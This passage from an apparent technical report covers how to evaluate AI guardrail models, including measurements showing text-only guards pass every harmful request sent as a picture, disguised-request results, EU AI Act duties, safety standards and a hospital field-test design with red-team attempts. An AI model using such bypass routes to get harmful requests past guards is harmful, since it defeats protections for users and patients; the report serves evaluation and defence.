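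Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in hardware, where one power cut can disable two sensors at once. They call this a common-cause failure. Part 6 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard gives a method for estimating the effect of such failures (IEC 2010), and the draft third edition of Part 2 adds requirements on them. The Part 6 method covers hardware and doesn't estimate how often two guard models will make the same mistake because they learned from similar data.

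A developer can measure how often two guards fail together by running both on the same unsafe cases and counting those that both miss. Guards that work in different ways should share fewer errors. For example, a dictionary of drug names is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a guard model.

### Which layer produced the refusal

When a system with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the guard or the main model. Most published results count both together, so a reader may credit the guard with all the refusals.

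The two are easy to separate, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the main model never receives the request. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as the guard's blocks. They then had an LLM judge identify refusals among the main model's own responses. The guard's share is

guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + main model's refusals)

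Researchers tested WildGuard in front of two main models that accept both text and images, with 100 harmful requests in each test. The guard and the main models stayed the same, and only the text that the guard received changed.

| What WildGuard received | Guard's blocks | Main model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A harmless sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
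| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can easily occur in a test but not in real use, where a guard never sees the request that an attacker has hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference software for running such tests stores only one version of each prompt, so a developer can give the guard the plain text without noticing. With this mistake, the largest measured benefit of another defence was a drop of 63 percentage points in successful attacks. With the text that an attacker would actually send, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant.

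The first row describes a real danger. In a separate test, the researchers wrote harmful requests in plain words and sent them either as text or as a picture of the text. WildGuard blocked all 100 text versions and Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 81. Neither blocked any of the pictures, because neither can read images. A guard that reads both text and images blocked 99 of the 100 requests in each form.

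The two text-only guards also passed 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, half of them chosen because they look harmful, so they passed all 300 inputs whatever the content. Someone who tested only the harmless pictures would have recorded no false alarms in 200 trials. By the rule of three, they would have correctly calculated a false-positive rate below 1.5% for a guard that is useless on requests sent as pictures.

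The benefit of a guard that reads images depends on the main model. When the main model refused most harmful pictures by itself, the system refused 91 of 100 with a text-only guard and all 100 with the guard that reads images. These totals are close even though the text-only guard contributed none of the 91 refusals. With Pixtral 12B, which often complies, 60% of the picture attacks succeeded without a guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

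Zhang and colleagues describe the guard's share as a measure of refusals, not of harm prevented. When a guard checks requests first, its share includes those it blocked that the main model would have refused anyway. To learn how much harm the guard prevents, a developer also has to run the same requests without it.

### How rarely studies test real use

Even in medicine, which has a tradition of trials, few studies of language models are trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used software to classify 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, meaning roughly that researchers compared groups or followed events as they happened. Only 84 were randomised trials.

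The share was 0.71% among records about safety guardrails, one of the lowest for any theme. The review's category may include more than the separate checks that this report calls guardrails, but the evidence on those checks alone is unlikely to be better. Even the 2.5% may overstate how often researchers test real use, because a prospective study doesn't have to involve a system that patients or doctors rely on.

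The better studies also tend to test older models. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints (papers published before peer review). About 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

Among studies of model families that were still receiving updates, randomised trials tested models about as recent as those in other studies, so the data don't support slow trials as the explanation. This comparison includes only 22 trials, so a small delay could have gone unnoticed. Still, it suggests that researchers could get more current evidence by choosing a newer model when they register the trial, or by designing the trial so they can replace the model partway through.

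Half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't give enough detail to identify the version, so a hospital can't tell whether those trials' results apply to the system it wants to buy. The problem is worse for guardrails, because replacing the main model, changing the threshold or compressing the guard can each change the result.

### What laws and standards demand

The EU AI Act requires evidence that high-risk systems are reliable but sets no numerical threshold. *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout the system's life. Article 9, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Developers therefore have to choose the measure and the passing score before the test, so they can't pick whichever looks best afterwards. They still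 have to justify that the miss rate they choose is appropriate.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. A system on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

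Some guardrails could fall under these rules as "safety components". The amended definition includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also includes components whose failure would endanger people, so a developer can't avoid the rules just by calling a guard a convenience feature. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product with high-risk safety components. A guard on a general chatbot would usually fall outside this category because the chatbot isn't that kind of product.

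The European Union has moved the main requirements for machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into the separate machinery law. The European Commission has to write the details so that they apply by August 2, 2028.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. It describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law sets no maximum failure rate here either.

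Engineering standards that could supply more detail aren't finished. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-1 closed on November 13, 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition.

The draft that BSI published divides AI software into classes. Engineers can handle class I with existing safety methods, so the standard applies to it directly. For class II, existing methods alone are not enough, and the standard applies only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification on functional safety and AI. The draft doesn't extend the standard to class III software, for which no suitable methods are known. An LLM-based guard is unlikely to be class I, so its developer would need at least the additional specification.

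That specification was still in preparation as of the latest published update. On April 11, 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples. Part 1 will contain the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, it will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The second arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture and will probably be easier to justify for a robot. For now, developers have ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

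### Designing a field test

In the meantime, a buyer has to design its own test. Suppose a hospital wants to put a guardrail on its doctors' tablets. The doctors send 100,000 queries a month, and about 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Before the test, the hospital should write down the highest miss rate, the highest false-positive rate and the longest delay it will accept.

**False alarms** are fairly easy to measure on local data. Clinicians could label a random sample of 3,000 harmless queries, taken from many doctors over several weeks so that one person's repeated question doesn't dominate. If the guard flags 30 of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%.

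Misses are much harder to measure. Suppose clinicians read 3,000 random queries that the guard passed and find nothing unsafe. By the rule of three, they can be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of passed queries are unsafe. But 0.1% of nearly 100,000 queries is about 100, which is how many unsafe queries the hospital expects in the whole month. So the clinicians could get this result even if the guard missed every unsafe query.

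The hospital therefore needs to add unsafe cases on purpose. Clinicians could write 300, including innocent questions whose answers fail to mention an emergency, and pair each with a similar harmless case. At least two clinicians should label every case without seeing the guard's verdict. They should label from scratch, whereas ExpGuard's experts checked existing labels. The 300 cases still cover only dangers the clinicians thought of. The hospital can find others by reading real queries that the guard passes but a different kind of check flags.

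The test should include every kind of input the tablets accept, such as photographs and pasted letters, with both harmful and harmless examples of each. A separate team should try to get past the guard for a fixed number of hours and record how long the first success took.

At first, the guard can record its verdicts without blocking anything, while the hospital's existing safeguards stay on. The hospital then sees how the main model responds to the queries the guard would have blocked. If the main model properly refuses nearly all of them, the guard adds little protection and may replace useful refusals with a stock message.

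The hospital should test the exact version it will use, with the same compression and a fixed threshold, on the same tablets with the main model loaded. It should report the 99th-percentile delay as well as the median. With only 100 timings, the 99th-percentile estimate would depend on one or two slow checks, while with 10,000, about 100 checks would be slower than the 99th percentile. The hospital should also count timeouts as misses if the system fails open and as false alarms if it fails closed.

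The hospital should rerun the stored cases after any update to the guard, the main model or the tablet's software, because an old threshold can stop working even when the guard still ranks cases correctly. If none of the 3,000 harmless queries gets a different verdict, the update probably changed fewer than 1 in 1,000 verdicts on similar queries. The hospital should keep some cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the guard to pass them. Labels on queries usually stay valid after an update, but a new main model writes new answers, so clinicians would have to label a fresh sample of answers each time that model changes.
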